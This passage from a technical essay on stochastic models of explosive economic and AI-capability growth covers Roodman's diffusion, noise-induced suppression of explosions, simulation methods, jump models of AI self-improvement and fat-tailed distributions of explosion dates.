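This is the same loss of σ²/2 as under constant-rate growth, except that it now grows in proportion to Y^B, as the superexponential component does. We can measure time with a clock that ticks faster as output rises, at a rate proportional to Y^B. Once output is large enough for δ not to matter, ln Y gains s − σ²/2 per tick on average, plus shocks of constant size.

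If the average gain is positive, ln Y can rise without limit. The ticks then shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, as doublings do in hyperbolic growth. If the average gain is zero or negative, ln Y always comes back down, and output never explodes. Output can therefore explode only when s is greater than σ²/2.

### The chance of ever exploding

Possible does not mean certain. When δ is negative, a run of bad luck can leave an economy so small that decay takes over for good. For positive B and s above σ²/2, Roodman's solution with absorption gives

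P(never explodes) = F(2·|δ|·Y₀^(−B)/(B·σ²) ; (2s/σ² − 1)/B)

Here Y₀ is the starting output, and F(x; k) is the probability that a random number from a gamma distribution with shape k is below x. If k is a whole number, that random number is the time until the kth event when events arrive at random, averaging one per unit of time. A larger Y₀ lowers the first argument of F, which lowers the chance that output never explodes. If δ is zero, the first argument is also zero, so every history eventually explodes. Every history also eventually explodes if δ is positive.

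With the constants from the full million years, the second argument is about 52, and the formula gives these results:

| Starting output per year | Without shocks | Chance of explosion with shocks |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | decays | 2% |
| $77 million | stands still | 38% |
| $100 million | explodes | 74% |
| $150 million | explodes | 98% |

The sharp threshold is now gradual. At $77 million the chance is below one half because shocks reduce typical growth. The first row is Roodman's estimate for 1 million BCE. When he simulated 99 histories from that point, one exploded within 250,000 years and the other 98 never escaped decay.

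Dividing the first argument of F by 1 − e^(−b·t) gives the probability that output has not exploded after t years. At first the divisor is tiny, so F is close to 1 and hardly any histories have exploded. As t grows, the divisor approaches 1 and the formula approaches the one above. For histories that have not exploded, the solution also gives the distribution of X at time t, as a weighted sum of gamma distributions with shapes 1, 2, 3 and so on.

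### When shocks prevent an explosion

Other models disagree about whether shocks can stop an explosion. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) considers AI that has taken over the work of its own engineers. Its level of development, A, follows

dA = k·A²·dt + σ·A²·dW

Without shocks, this is hyperbolic growth with a scale effect of 1. Kendiukhov simulated it for 200 periods with k and σ both at 0.05. Growth took off after about 26, 85 and 180 periods in three runs, and in some runs it never did. With k at 0.01 and σ at 0.1, growth did not explode in any reasonable time. He concludes that large enough fluctuations can prevent a singularity. He also found that high volatility can make hyperbolic growth look exponential, so an observer might not recognize it.

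For this equation the true result is stronger. Góra, in *Population explosion suppressed by noise*, discusses a theorem by the mathematicians Xuerong Mao, Glenn Marion and Eric Renshaw about a population x that follows

dx = r·x·(1 + x)·dt + σ·x²·dW

Without shocks, x explodes, but shocks of any size keep it finite forever with probability 1. Góra explains this by substituting y = 1/x, which makes the size of the shocks constant and adds an upward push of σ²/y. This push grows without limit as y approaches zero, so y can never reach zero. Kendiukhov's equation has the same push. In Roodman's equation, the corresponding term is a constant, which a strong enough s can overcome.

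The difference lies in how the shocks scale with size. If percentage shocks are proportional to Y^q, they reduce typical growth by an amount proportional to Y^(2q), while superexponential growth is proportional to Y^B. For large Y, the term with the larger exponent dominates.

| Percentage shocks | Loss in typical growth | Can output explode? |
|---|---|---|
| the same at every size | σ²/2 | yes, however large σ is |
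| proportional to Y^(B/2), as in Roodman's equation | σ²·Y^B/2 | only if s is above σ²/2 |
| proportional to Y^B, as in Kendiukhov's and Góra's | σ²·Y^(2B)/2 | no, however small σ is |

Real shocks may not grow as the last row requires. *Statistical Analysis of the Stochastic Super-Exponential Growth Model* (Avila, 2011) distinguishes two sources of randomness in populations. The luck of individual births and deaths averages out in large populations, so its percentage effect shrinks with size. Epidemics, crop failures and volcanic eruptions have roughly the same percentage effect on large and small populations. Neither source of randomness could prevent an explosion. Shocks grow like Y^B when the strength of the feedback itself fluctuates, so a faster-growing system has proportionally larger swings.

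Avila models such fluctuations too but finds that the population always explodes, because Avila uses a different convention to interpret the equation. Roodman, Kendiukhov and Góra use Itô's convention, under which the effect of a shock depends on the size of the system just before it. Avila uses Stratonovich's, under which the effect depends on the average of the sizes before and after. This makes the effects of upward shocks larger and those of downward shocks smaller, which amounts to extra growth that exactly offsets the push keeping Góra's population finite.

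In Avila's model, the transformed variable falls at a constant average rate, with shocks of constant volatility, and is certain to reach zero, the point of explosion. The average explosion time is the same as without shocks, but the most likely time is always earlier, because a minority of very late explosions balances the many early ones in the average. For example, one illustrative set of constants gives an average of 20 years, a standard deviation of 14 years and a most likely time of 10 years.

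Itô's convention suits shocks that are independent of everything up to the moment they arrive, and Stratonovich's suits rapid disturbances that each last briefly. Góra notes that a robust stabilizing effect arguably should not depend on the choice of convention. Roodman's condition depends on it too. If his equation followed Stratonovich's convention with the same constants, an explosion would be possible for any positive s. Noise is therefore a weak reason to rule out an explosion, since it prevents one only under Itô's convention and only if percentage shocks grow quickly enough with size.

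Even where noise keeps the population finite, it may permit an enormous takeoff. In Góra's model, the superexponential part of growth matches the constant-rate part when the population size, x, is 1. If r is 10,000 times σ², the most likely long-run size is about 5,000. Proving that the population stays finite therefore does little to help forecast how quickly it would grow a thousandfold.

### Simulating the equation

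Simulation is the usual way to study variants that have no solution in formulas. The standard method, named after Euler and Maruyama, replaces the instant dt with a short step h:

1. Start from the chosen value of Y.
2. Draw a random number η from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Add (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·h + σ·Y^(1+B/2)·√h·η to Y.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until Y passes a ceiling, which counts as takeoff, or time runs out.
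5. Run thousands of histories and record the quantiles of Y at each date, and the share that have passed the ceiling.

The shock is multiplied by √h rather than h because its variance has to be proportional to time. In the test of his estimation method, Roodman used steps of 0.1 years and stopped each simulated history when output reached $100 trillion a year or after 25,000 years. At $100 trillion, output was growing by less than 1% per step, so the simulation never came near the explosion, where the method breaks down.

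With a fixed step, the method holds the growth rate constant within each step. Near an explosion the true rate rises enormously in that time, so simulated explosions come too late. Kendiukhov's first example puts the explosion without shocks at 25 periods, possibly for this reason. If A starts at 1, as his second example implies, the exact answer is 1/0.05, or 20, but a simulation with steps of one full period takes off at about the 25th. After that, A roughly squares at every step, and within about ten more steps it is too large for the computer's usual number format. The program then reports an overflow. The date of the overflow depends on the step size and should not be read as an explosion time.

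Large time steps in a simulation can also produce explosions that are impossible under the equation itself. In the exact version of Kendiukhov's first example, A would eventually fluctuate around a median of 15 and exceed 1,000 only about 0.001% of the time. The takeoffs in his simulations therefore probably result from the step size.

Góra had the opposite problem of populations falling below zero. Although his steps were only about 0.000015 time units long, a large population still had a 49.8% chance of turning negative at the next step when σ equalled r. He stopped each run when x turned negative or passed 10²⁰, and nearly all ended because x turned negative. The more accurate Milstein scheme more than doubled the longest average survival times but did not remove the problem. Another popular method, the Heun method, follows Stratonovich's convention, so it solves a different equation.

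Shortening the step as growth speeds up, so that Y never changes by more than about 1% in a step, removes most of the delay. Simulating ln Y keeps output positive, but the program must subtract σ²/2 from the growth term. Simulating X avoids overflow because X falls to zero when Y explodes. A discrete step can carry X below zero, where √X is undefined, so the program should stop there and count the history as exploded. Repeating the simulation with half the step size shows whether the results depend on step size.

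Roodman's equation also allows an exact check. His formula for the share of histories that have exploded by time t means that a single random number is enough to produce an explosion time. Draw G from a gamma distribution with shape (2s/σ² − 1)/B. With δ negative and X₀ = Y₀^(−B), the history never explodes if G is at most b·X₀/a. Otherwise it explodes at

T = −(1/b)·ln(1 − b·X₀/(a·G))

A computer can make ten thousand draws in a fraction of a second. If a step-by-step simulation of the same equation gives a noticeably different spread of explosion times, its steps are too long.

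## Modelling progress as separate breakthroughs and setbacks

Research sometimes advances in single steps, as when someone finds a better method and everyone switches to it. A diffusion can't represent these steps because its paths are continuous. Li and colleagues built a model in which AI progress consists entirely of such steps. Capability, A, stays constant between improvements and jumps to a higher level when one arrives. They call this a Good process, after I. J. Good.

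### One improvement at a time

Improvements arrive at random, at an average rate proportional to A^ε, where ε is the scale effect for AI software. When ε is positive, a more capable system finds improvements more often. Each improvement multiplies A by 1 + h, so h is 0.01 for a gain of 1% and 1 for a doubling.

The wait for the next improvement follows an exponential distribution, so the improvement is equally likely to arrive at any moment, however long people have already waited. About 63% of waits are shorter than the average, and about 5% are more than three times the average.

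In this example, every improvement doubles capability, and ε = 0.39, from the central estimates of Chan and colleagues. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the first improvement takes 4.5 months on average. Each doubling makes improvements arrive 2^0.39, or 1.31, times as often, so the second takes 3.43 months on average, the third 2.62, and so on. To simulate a history, a computer multiplies each average wait by a new random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The table shows one invented history through five doublings.

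| Capability | Average wait for the next doubling (months) | Random number | Actual wait | Date of the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 | 0.41 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3.43 | 2.10 | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 9.4 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 1.7 | 11.2 |
| 16 | 1.53 | 1.32 | 2.0 | 13.2 |

This history reaches 32 times its starting capability after 13.2 months, slightly sooner than the average of 14.1, even though the second doubling takes more than seven months. All the later doublings together take 4.9 months on average.

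### The mean and spread of the explosion time

If every improvement is the same size, each average wait is a fixed fraction of the one before. Call that fraction q, which equals (1 + h)^(−ε), and call the first average wait w. The explosion time is the sum of all the waits:

T = w·(e₀ + q·e₁ + q²·e₂ + …)

Here e₀, e₁, e₂ and so on are the random numbers from the simulation, each independent of the others. When ε is positive, q is below 1, and the average waits form a geometric series with a finite sum:

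mean of T = w + w·q + w·q² + … = w/(1 − q)

The standard deviation of an exponential wait equals its mean, so its variance is the square of its mean. The variances of independent waits add up, which gives another geometric series:

variance of T = w² + w²·q² + w²·q⁴ + … = w²/(1 − q²)

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and measures the spread in relative terms. Here it is

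√((1 − q)/(1 + q))

For improvements that double capability, q is 0.763. The mean explosion time is then 19.0 months, with a standard deviation of 7.0 months and a coefficient of variation of 37%. Chan and colleagues had estimated that nine doublings would take about 17 months, by adding up the shrinking doubling times. Li and colleagues point out that this equals, up to rounding, the random model's mean of 17.3 months for nine doublings.

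Smaller improvements have to arrive more often to keep up the same pace. Li and colleagues hold the initial average growth of ln A constant at g = ln 2/4.5, or 0.154 a month, so the average first wait is ln(1 + h)/g. As h shrinks, 1 − q approaches ε·ln(1 + h). The ln(1 + h) terms then cancel, and the mean explosion time approaches 1/(ε·g), or 16.65 months, the same as under the smooth growth law. The coefficient of variation approaches √(ε·ln(1 + h)/2), which falls to zero as h does. A model with many tiny improvements therefore behaves like the smooth curve, but the spread shrinks slowly, since halving it requires improvements about a quarter of the size.

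### Why larger improvements widen the range

Li and colleagues calculated the exact distribution of the explosion time for four sizes of improvement, all with ε = 0.39 and the same g.

| Gain from each improvement | Average first wait | Mean explosion time (months) | 5% quantile | 95% quantile | Chance of explosion within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 16.7 | 15.5 | 17.9 | 1 in 9 trillion |
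| 10% | 19 days | 17.0 | 13.4 | 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 100% | 4.5 months | 19.0 | 9.7 | 31.9 | 14.0% |
| 900% | 15 months | 25.2 | 6.9 | 57.0 | 19.6% |

With 1% improvements, capability doubles only after 70 of them, so short and long waits mostly cancel out. With 900% improvements, the wait for the first one makes up 15 of the 25 months on average and accounts for 83% of the variance. If the first improvement comes within a few months, the explosion can follow well within the first year, but if it takes four years, the explosion will take at least that long.

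A single slow improvement at the start is enough to make the explosion late, whereas an early explosion requires several short waits in a row. The distribution is therefore lopsided, with the 95% quantile further from the mean than the 5% quantile. The tail of late dates is still thin. With doublings, once the wait is long, the remaining probability falls by about 63% every 4.5 months, and the chance of waiting more than five years is about 1 in 7,000. The fat tail that Li and colleagues found comes from uncertainty about ε, which this calculation treats as known.

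Some features of the table depend on what the calculation holds constant, because a "doubling time of 4.5 months" can mean several things when progress comes in jumps. Li and colleagues fix the average growth of ln A. Fixing the average percentage growth at 15.4% a month instead would make 100% improvements arrive every 6.5 months (100 / 15.4). The mean explosion time for improvements of this size would rise from 19.0 to 27.4 months, and the chance of an explosion within a year would fall from 14% to about 2%. For 900% improvements, the mean would rise from 25 to 99 months.

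A third option is to fix the average time that A takes to reach twice its starting value. The smooth curve then explodes after 19.0 months, which is also the mean for improvements that double capability. The difference between 16.65 and 19.0 months therefore comes from the choice of definition, not from luck. The coefficient of variation is the same under all three conventions, so larger improvements widen the range in relative terms whichever is used, but the 14% and 20% chances of an explosion within a year depend on the convention.

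### Improvements of different sizes

Real improvements vary in size, which makes the date of the explosion harder to predict. Li and colleagues prove that, among all models with the same initial arrival rate and the same mean explosion time, the one with improvements of equal size has the smallest spread of explosion times. A large early improvement shortens every later wait, while a run of small ones leaves the waits long, so random sizes add to the uncertainty from random timing.

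If ln(1 + H) follows an exponential distribution, where H is the random size of an improvement, the explosion time follows a gamma distribution. In an example from Li and colleagues, half of the improvements add less than 34%, but one in ten adds more than about 170%. The first improvement takes 2.8 months to arrive on average, and the explosion time has a mean of 19.4 months and a standard deviation of 7.3 months. If every improvement were 48%, both averages would be the same, but the standard deviation of the explosion time would be only 5.4 months.

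Nobody has measured how large real improvements are, and even counting them is difficult. Li and colleagues mention a collection of 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model, which OpenAI released in October 2026. OpenAI had grouped them into 372 families of related results, and three manuscripts were removed a day later because of a sign error. An observer could therefore count 722, 719 or 372 new ideas. The choice also affects the model, because if several exponential waits have to pass before researchers count one improvement, the combined wait is not exponential and the formulas above don't apply.

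### Why explosion is certain without setbacks

In this model, luck affects when an explosion happens but not whether it does. When ε is positive, the average waits add up to a finite total, so the explosion time is finite with probability 1. When ε is zero or negative, the waits never get shorter on average, so infinitely many of them take infinite time and no explosion occurs. The boundary is a returns ratio of 1, as in the smooth law. Li and colleagues prove this for any distribution of improvement sizes, including fat-tailed ones with an infinite average.

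The result requires the sizes of improvements to be independent of one another, every improvement to be positive, and ε to stay fixed. Capability never explodes if physical limits eventually stop the arrival rate from rising, or if the rate rises too slowly. For example, average waits of w, w/2, w/3 and so on give a random version of the superexponential growth without explosion that Ord describes. A related model by Li and colleagues also has no explosion if each improvement takes a fixed time to deploy.

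Shocks can prevent an explosion in Roodman's model but not in the jump model of Li and colleagues. In the jump model, improvements arrive at a rate proportional to A^ε, where A is capability, and the variance of ln A builds up in proportion to the number of improvements. The typical size of the random part of percentage growth is therefore proportional to A^(ε/2). Despite the different equations, Roodman's shocks scale with output in the same way, but they go both up and down, so large ones can stop the logarithm of output from rising on average. The jumps can't do this to capability because every jump raises ln A.

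### Breakthroughs and setbacks together

AI research can also suffer setbacks, such as when a lab loses a training run, a chip shortage reduces its computing power, or a war destroys its data centers. In the jump model, a setback is an event that multiplies A by a number below 1. Li and colleagues leave such events out, but the older mathematics they build on allows for them.

*Exponential functionals of Lévy processes* (Bertoin and Yor, 2005) surveys that mathematics. A Lévy process is a random process whose changes over separate periods are independent and whose changes over periods of equal length have the same distribution. The Wiener process is one example, and others jump up or down at random times.

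The logarithm of capability is not a Lévy process in calendar time, because events speed up as A rises. It becomes one on a clock that speeds up with them. Let the clock tick at a rate of κ·A^ε a month, where κ is a constant, so that one event arrives per tick on average, whatever the level of capability. Write L(u) for the change in ln A after u ticks. A tick lasts 1/(κ·A^ε) months, so adding up all the ticks gives the explosion time:

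T = (1/(κ·A₀^ε)) × ∫ e^(−ε·L(u)) du, with u running from 0 to infinity

Mathematicians call this integral an exponential functional. Bertoin and Yor give a theorem that it is finite with probability 1 if L drifts towards plus infinity, and infinite with probability 1 otherwise. For ordinary distributions of event sizes, the drift depends on the average change in ln A per event. If that average is positive, the ticks shorten fast enough that their total length is finite. If it is zero or negative, L keeps returning to its starting level or falls below it, and the total is infinite.

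For example, if every breakthrough doubles capability and every setback destroys 90% of it, it takes about 3.3 breakthroughs to make up for one setback. Explosions therefore become impossible when setbacks make up more than 23% of events. The table shows the theorem's results for this invented case, with ε = 0.39 and the first event, good or bad, arriving after 4.5 months on average.

| Share of events that are setbacks | Average change in ln A per event | Explosion | Mean explosion time |
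|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.69 | certain | 19.0 months |
| 5% | +0.54 | certain | 29.5 months |
| 10% | +0.39 | certain | 66.5 months |
| 20% | +0.09 | certain | infinite |
| 25% | −0.06 | impossible | – |

In the last row, an event raises capability by 52% on average, yet no history explodes. As in a diffusion, a few lucky histories pull the average up, and whether capability explodes depends on the average change in its logarithm.

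In the row with 20% setbacks, every history explodes, but the mean explosion time is infinite. A breakthrough multiplies the average length of the next wait by 0.76, and a setback multiplies it by 2.45. When more than 14% of events are setbacks, the average of these factors, weighted by how often each event occurs, is above 1. The average wait then grows from one event to the next, so the average waits add up to an infinite mean explosion time, even though the waits shrink in a typical history.

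The infinite mean is a sign of a fat tail. Bertoin and Yor report that, when setbacks are possible, the chance of an explosion time longer than t falls as t^(−θ) under fairly general conditions. The exponent θ is the positive number for which the average of e^(−θ·ε·L), taken over a single event, equals 1. With 10% setbacks, θ is about 1.6, so the variance is infinite and, far out in the tail, a wait ten times as long is only about 38 times less likely. With 20% setbacks, θ is about 0.3. Without setbacks the tail is thin, so allowing for them can turn a modest range of explosion times into one where an explosion might take decades or centuries, even if all the constants are known exactly.

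Bertoin and Yor list several cases in which the whole distribution has a simple formula. One of these is Roodman's equation with δ set to zero, for which the all-or-nothing theorem gives the same condition as before, that s must be above σ²/2. *Recent developments in exponential functionals of Lévy processes* (Minchev and Savov, 2025) reviews the two decades of work since Bertoin and Yor's paper.

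### Setbacks that come by the calendar

In the jump model, the starting level of capability does not affect whether an explosion happens. Starting with ten times the capability shortens every average wait between events by 59% but leaves the average change in ln A per event the same. Early bad luck therefore only delays an explosion.

This depends on setbacks becoming more frequent as research speeds up. The assumption suits failures of the research itself, since a lab that does ten times as many training runs can have ten times as many fail, but it suits wars and chip shortages much less well. Taken literally, the case with 10% setbacks has infinitely many 90% losses in the last moments before the explosion, which no outside cause could produce.

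A setback tied to calendar time works more like the negative δ in Roodman's equation. Ticks last a long time while the economy is small, so a lot of output decays between them, but once the economy is large they are so short that decay hardly matters. The starting level and early luck therefore affect whether output ever explodes. Using constants fitted to the data since 10,000 BCE, Roodman puts the chance that output never explodes at about 10⁻⁶⁹, because the world economy was already so large by 2019.

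Adding an outside shock to the model of Li and colleagues has a similar effect. The shock ends AI research permanently and arrives at a random time, after ten years on average. If each improvement doubles capability, the explosion has an 85% chance of coming first. That chance rises to 94% if research starts with ten times the capability, and falls to 68% if it starts with a tenth. With more capability at the start, the explosion happens sooner, so the shock has less time to arrive first.

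Research on branching processes, which describe populations whose members reproduce independently and at random, supports the distinction. *Explosion of continuous-state branching processes with competition in Lévy environment* (2022) includes random outside shocks that hit the whole population at once. These shocks don't seem to affect whether the population can explode, because they don't become more frequent as it grows, but they can change the probability that it does. For a related model, *Asymptotic behaviour of exponential functionals of Lévy processes* (Palau, Pardo and Smadi, 2016) derives the probability that a population remains finite under a given series of outside shocks. This probability falls exponentially with the starting size. If the shocks reduce the population strongly enough over time, it has a positive chance of never exploding.

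The same thing happens in a model of how inventions build on each other, described in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019). The model starts with a collection of tools or ideas, any combination of which can produce a new one. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of items, so the collection grows slowly for a long time and then explodes. In the paper's example, a collection of 10 items explodes after 242 units of time on average. The standard deviation is only 12 because the growth comes from many small additions.

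Items can also disappear, as harness shops did after the invention of the car. Steel and colleagues prove that if each item disappears at a constant average rate, every history ends either in an explosion or with no items left. In their example, a single item on its own gives rise to a new one at an average rate of 0.01 per unit of time. If each item also disappears at that rate, the standard formula for processes of this kind gives a 16% chance of explosion when starting with 3 items, 51% with 10, and 96% with 30.

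## How one starting point leads to fat-tailed outcomes

We can summarize a set of simulated histories by comparing how large the system is in each one on a chosen date, or by comparing when each one reaches a chosen size or explodes. One of these distributions can have a fat tail when the other has a thin one. A fat tail in sizes comes from histories that are about to explode on the chosen date, while a fat tail in dates comes from histories that stay slow for a very long time.

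### The level reached by a given date

Suppose a history of world output will explode at time T. Close to the explosion the constant-rate component hardly matters, and without further shocks the growth law gives output at an earlier time t as

y = (B·s·(T − t))^(−1/B)

Output is therefore above a high level y only during the last y^(−B)/(B·s) years before the explosion. A history that is above y at time t, but has not yet exploded, must explode within that many years after t. Write f(t) for the probability density of the explosion date, meaning the chance per year of exploding around time t. For large y,

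P(above y at time t, not yet exploded) ≈ f(t) · y^(−B)/(B·s)

This is a power law. In Roodman's preferred fit to world output, B is 0.552, so a tenfold higher level is only about 3.6 times less likely.

Shocks during the final approach do not change the power law's exponent. Roodman shows that the transformed variable X = Y^(−B), which is zero when output is infinite, has a finite, non-zero probability density just above zero. The chance that X is below a small number x is therefore proportional to x. Output exceeds y when X is below y^(−B), so for large y the chance of this is proportional to y^(−B). This is the same power law as before, with s − σ²/2 in place of s. *A Master Equation for Power Laws* (2022) lists inverting a quantity, as this substitution does, among the three main ways to turn an ordinary distribution into a power law.

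The next table applies Roodman's exact solution to the year 2045, starting from 2019 output and keeping the constants at their preferred values. By then, 37% of histories have exploded.

| Output in 2045 as a multiple of 2019 output | Chance of being above this, but not yet exploded |
|---|---|
| 10 | 45% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 4.4% |
| 10,000 | 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.35% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10% |

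From 1,000 upwards, the chances fall by a factor of about 3.6 per row, as the formula predicts. The table illustrates the shape of the tail and is not a forecast, because growth since 1960 has not accelerated as much as these constants imply.

Constant-rate growth with shocks has a much thinner tail. In the earlier example, with average growth of 3% a year and volatility of 10%, output has a 1.8% chance of growing more than 100-fold in a century. The chance of growing more than 1,000-fold is about 1 in 190,000, and more than 10,000-fold about 1 in 100 billion. With each further factor of ten, the probability falls by a far larger factor than before, which is typical of a lognormal distribution. The distribution also has a finite average.

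The formula gives a fatter tail for a smaller B, which seems odd because growth has a constant rate when B is zero. But f(t) also shrinks, so the tail contains hardly any probability even though it falls slowly. When B is tiny, an explosion is so far in the future that almost no history is close to one on any date of interest.

The same argument works for AI software, with ε in place of B. At ε = 0.39, reaching ten times the capability is about 2.5 times less likely. In the jump model of Li and colleagues, capability can take only certain values, so the tail falls in steps, but the steps follow the same power law.

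These tails make the average output infinite. The average is the sum of each output level multiplied by its probability. In the table, each row has ten times the output of the row above but is only 3.6 times less likely, so it adds nearly three times as much to the average, and these contributions never stop growing. The average is infinite whenever B is 1 or less, even if one leaves out the histories that have already exploded. Including those histories makes it infinite for any positive B.

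Average capability can be infinite even when the risk of an explosion is negligible. When each improvement adds 1% to capability, the chance of an explosion within a year is 1 in 9 trillion, but average capability after a year is still infinite. Li and colleagues point out that the average logarithm of capability is infinite too, because of the histories in which capability explodes.

A power law in levels is not enough to show that growth is superexponential. An appendix to *Generalised central limit theorems for growth rate distribution of complex systems* (2013) shows that ordinary exponential growth also produces one if it stops at a random time. Suppose new technologies each spread at 30% a year and have a 10% chance per year of stalling for good. Their final sizes then follow a power law, with a few enormous successes among many small ones. The share of technologies that reach a given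 size falls only by about half when that size is ten times larger.

### The date of the explosion

Whether dates have a fat tail depends on the kind of shock. The tail is thin in the jump model with known constants. If every improvement doubles capability and the first takes 4.5 months on average, the chance of waiting longer than t months is close to 90·e^(−t/4.5) for large t, or about 1 in 4 billion for ten years. Capability never falls in this model, so a slow start doesn't lengthen later waits.

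In Roodman's diffusion, shocks can also reduce output, so early bad luck slows everything that follows. If δ is zero, his formula for the probability that output has not exploded by time t becomes

P(T > t) = F(X₀/(a·t); k), with k = (2s/σ² − 1)/B

Here a is σ²·B²/2, and X₀ and F are as before. The explosion time is X₀/a divided by a random number from a gamma distribution with shape k, so it follows an inverse gamma distribution.

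For a long wait, X₀/(a·t) is small. When x is small, F(x; k) is approximately x^k/Γ(k + 1), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole. Substituting gives

P(T > t) ≈ (X₀/(a·t))^k / Γ(k + 1)

so the tail is a power law with index k, and far enough out, doubling the wait divides its probability by 2^k. The general rule for setbacks that Bertoin and Yor report gives the same index.

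Whether this tail matters depends on k. The explosion time has a finite mean only if k > 1, or equivalently s > σ²(1+B)/2, and a finite variance only if k > 2. If k were 1.5, the variance would be infinite, and a tenfold longer wait would be only about 32 times less likely. Roodman's estimates of k, from data since 10,000 BCE, are much higher.

| Series | Index k | Doubling a very long wait divides its probability by |
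|---|---|---|
| World population | 39.3 | 680 billion |
| World output | 23.8 | 14 million |
| World output per person | 4.8 | 28 |
| French output per person | 4.5 | 23 |

For world output, the fat tail adds little chance of a very late explosion. With the constants fixed at their preferred values, the median explosion date is 2047, and the 5% and 95% quantiles are 2039 and 2059. The chance of an explosion later than 2069 is about 0.5%, and the chance of one later than 2119 is about 1 in 7 million. The fitted δ is slightly negative, but too close to zero to affect these figures. The tails for output per person are noticeably fatter, although Roodman considers his equation less suitable for those series.

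*Power laws and stretched exponentials in a noisy finite-time-singularity model* gives a similar result for a separate model from physics, in which a quantity moves at random while a force pulls it towards a singularity at zero. The probability density of the time it takes to reach zero has a power-law tail with exponent 3/2 + λ/(2Δ), where λ is the strength of the pull and Δ the strength of the noise. The chance that the quantity has not yet reached zero falls with an exponent smaller by one. A stronger pull or weaker noise thins the tail, as a larger s or smaller σ does in Roodman's model. If λ is less than Δ, the average time to reach zero is infinite.

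### When the constants are uncertain

The date calculations so far assume the constants are known, so they include only the randomness in the growth path. Uncertainty about the constants can fatten the tail even when growth has no randomness.

Under the smooth law for AI software, the explosion time is 1/(ε·g), where g is the initial growth rate. The wait is longer than t only if ε is below 1/(g·t). Suppose that ε might lie anywhere around zero, and write π₀ for its probability density at exactly zero. For large t, the probability that ε lies between 0 and 1/(g·t) is then about π₀/(g·t). Dividing by the probability that an explosion happens at all gives

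P(T > t, given ε > 0) ≈ π₀ / (g · t · P(ε > 0))

A wait ten times as long is only ten times less likely, which makes the average wait infinite.

Li and colleagues prove that the jump model has exactly the same tail. When ε is close to zero, capability needs a very large number of improvements before the waits become short. Good and bad luck then mostly cancel out, so path noise has almost no effect on the longest waits.

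The result can be illustrated with a lognormal distribution for the returns ratio r that matches a published 90% range of 0.727 to 2.094, with β fixed at 1.01 and initial growth equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months. The probability that r exceeds 1 is then 0.743. If it does, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7.4% chance of waiting more than ten. For long periods, the probability of waiting longer than a given time is approximately 8.67 months divided by that time, which gives 0.7% for a century.

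Under these assumptions, parameter uncertainty spreads out the time to explosion much more than path noise does. If growth is smooth and r is uncertain but above 1, the 5% and 95% quantiles of that time are 5.4 months and 14.7 years. If r is fixed at 1.386 and each improvement doubles capability, they are 9.7 and 31.9 months. The first range excludes the 26% chance that r is at or below 1, in which case no explosion ever happens. When that chance is included, the probability of no explosion within ten years is 31%.

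Li and colleagues present the distribution of r as an illustration, not an estimate fitted to AI development. The 1/t tail requires some probability density at r = 1 but doesn't otherwise depend on the distribution's exact shape. If evidence showed that r was either below 1 or at least 1.1, every explosion in the smooth model would happen within about 64 months, and the tail would vanish. Reducing uncertainty about r near 1 is therefore more useful for ruling out long waits than reducing it near 2.

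More data cannot remove path noise in the same way. If every improvement doubles capability and the constants are known, the remaining wait until the explosion always averages 4.2 times the current average doubling time. The standard deviation of that wait shrinks as the explosion gets closer, but it stays at 37% of the average wait.

For world output, the two sources of uncertainty are closer in size. With Roodman's preferred constants, path noise gives the explosion date a standard deviation of about six years. Uncertainty about the constants gives the median date a standard error of about eight years. If the two are independent, the combined standard deviation is about ten years. There is no practical 1/t tail, because the estimate of B is 11 standard errors above zero. For AI research, by contrast, r = 1 is well inside the range. The standard errors for world output assume that the equation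 is correct, so they cannot rule out a change in how growth works.

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies a related idea to the damage an AI system might do. If some property of the system varies randomly around a critical threshold, the distribution of losses can have a power-law tail. One version of the argument requires losses to grow without limit near the threshold, as the explosion time does near r = 1. The paper's own example does not meet that condition, because the jump in the system's state shrinks to zero at the threshold. Uncertainty about which side of a threshold a system is on does not by itself produce a fat tail.

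### Whether an infinite average matters

These infinite averages may be artefacts. World output cannot be infinite, and explosions in the distant future don't matter to a forecast for the next few decades. One way to test this is to limit output and the time horizon and see which results change.

In the illustration with uncertain r, we can count every wait beyond a cut-off date as ending on that date. The table includes only cases in which r exceeds 1.

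| Cut-off | Average wait | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 31 months | 17.3 months |
| 100 years | 51 months | 17.3 months |
| 1,000 years | 71 months | 17.3 months |
| none | infinite | 17.3 months |

The average is now finite, but it grows by about 20 months with each tenfold extension of the cut-off. The median and all other quantiles before the cut-off stay the same.

A ceiling on world output has a stronger effect. If output in the 2045 histories discussed above cannot exceed 1,000 times its 2019 level, even in histories that would otherwise have exploded, average output in 2045 is about 460 times the 2019 level. With a ceiling of a million times, the average is about 376,000 times. The median is about 145 times in both cases. An average like this mainly reflects the chosen ceiling, so anyone who needs one, for example to weigh costs against benefits, has to justify the ceiling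 first.

The medians and quantiles still hold because this ceiling affects a history only when output reaches it. A physical limit that slowed growth well before then would also lower the upper quantiles, and perhaps the median. If a limit eventually stops the growth rate from rising, no history explodes, so the explosion date has no meaning, but the date at which capability reaches a stated finite level is still meaningful.

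Using a finite level also removes the 1/t tail. Under the smooth law, the time for efficiency to grow by a factor M is

(1 − M^(−ε))/(ε·g)

When ε is positive, this time is always less than ln(M)/g, the time growth would take at a constant rate. For a thousandfold gain, that limit is 45 months, so efficiency rises a thousandfold within 45 months even in the 15% of cases where the explosion takes more than five years. If we include the cases where r is below 1, the median time to a thousandfold gain is 22 months and the 95% quantile is 11 years. The average is also finite, because the time stays below 600 years however small r is.

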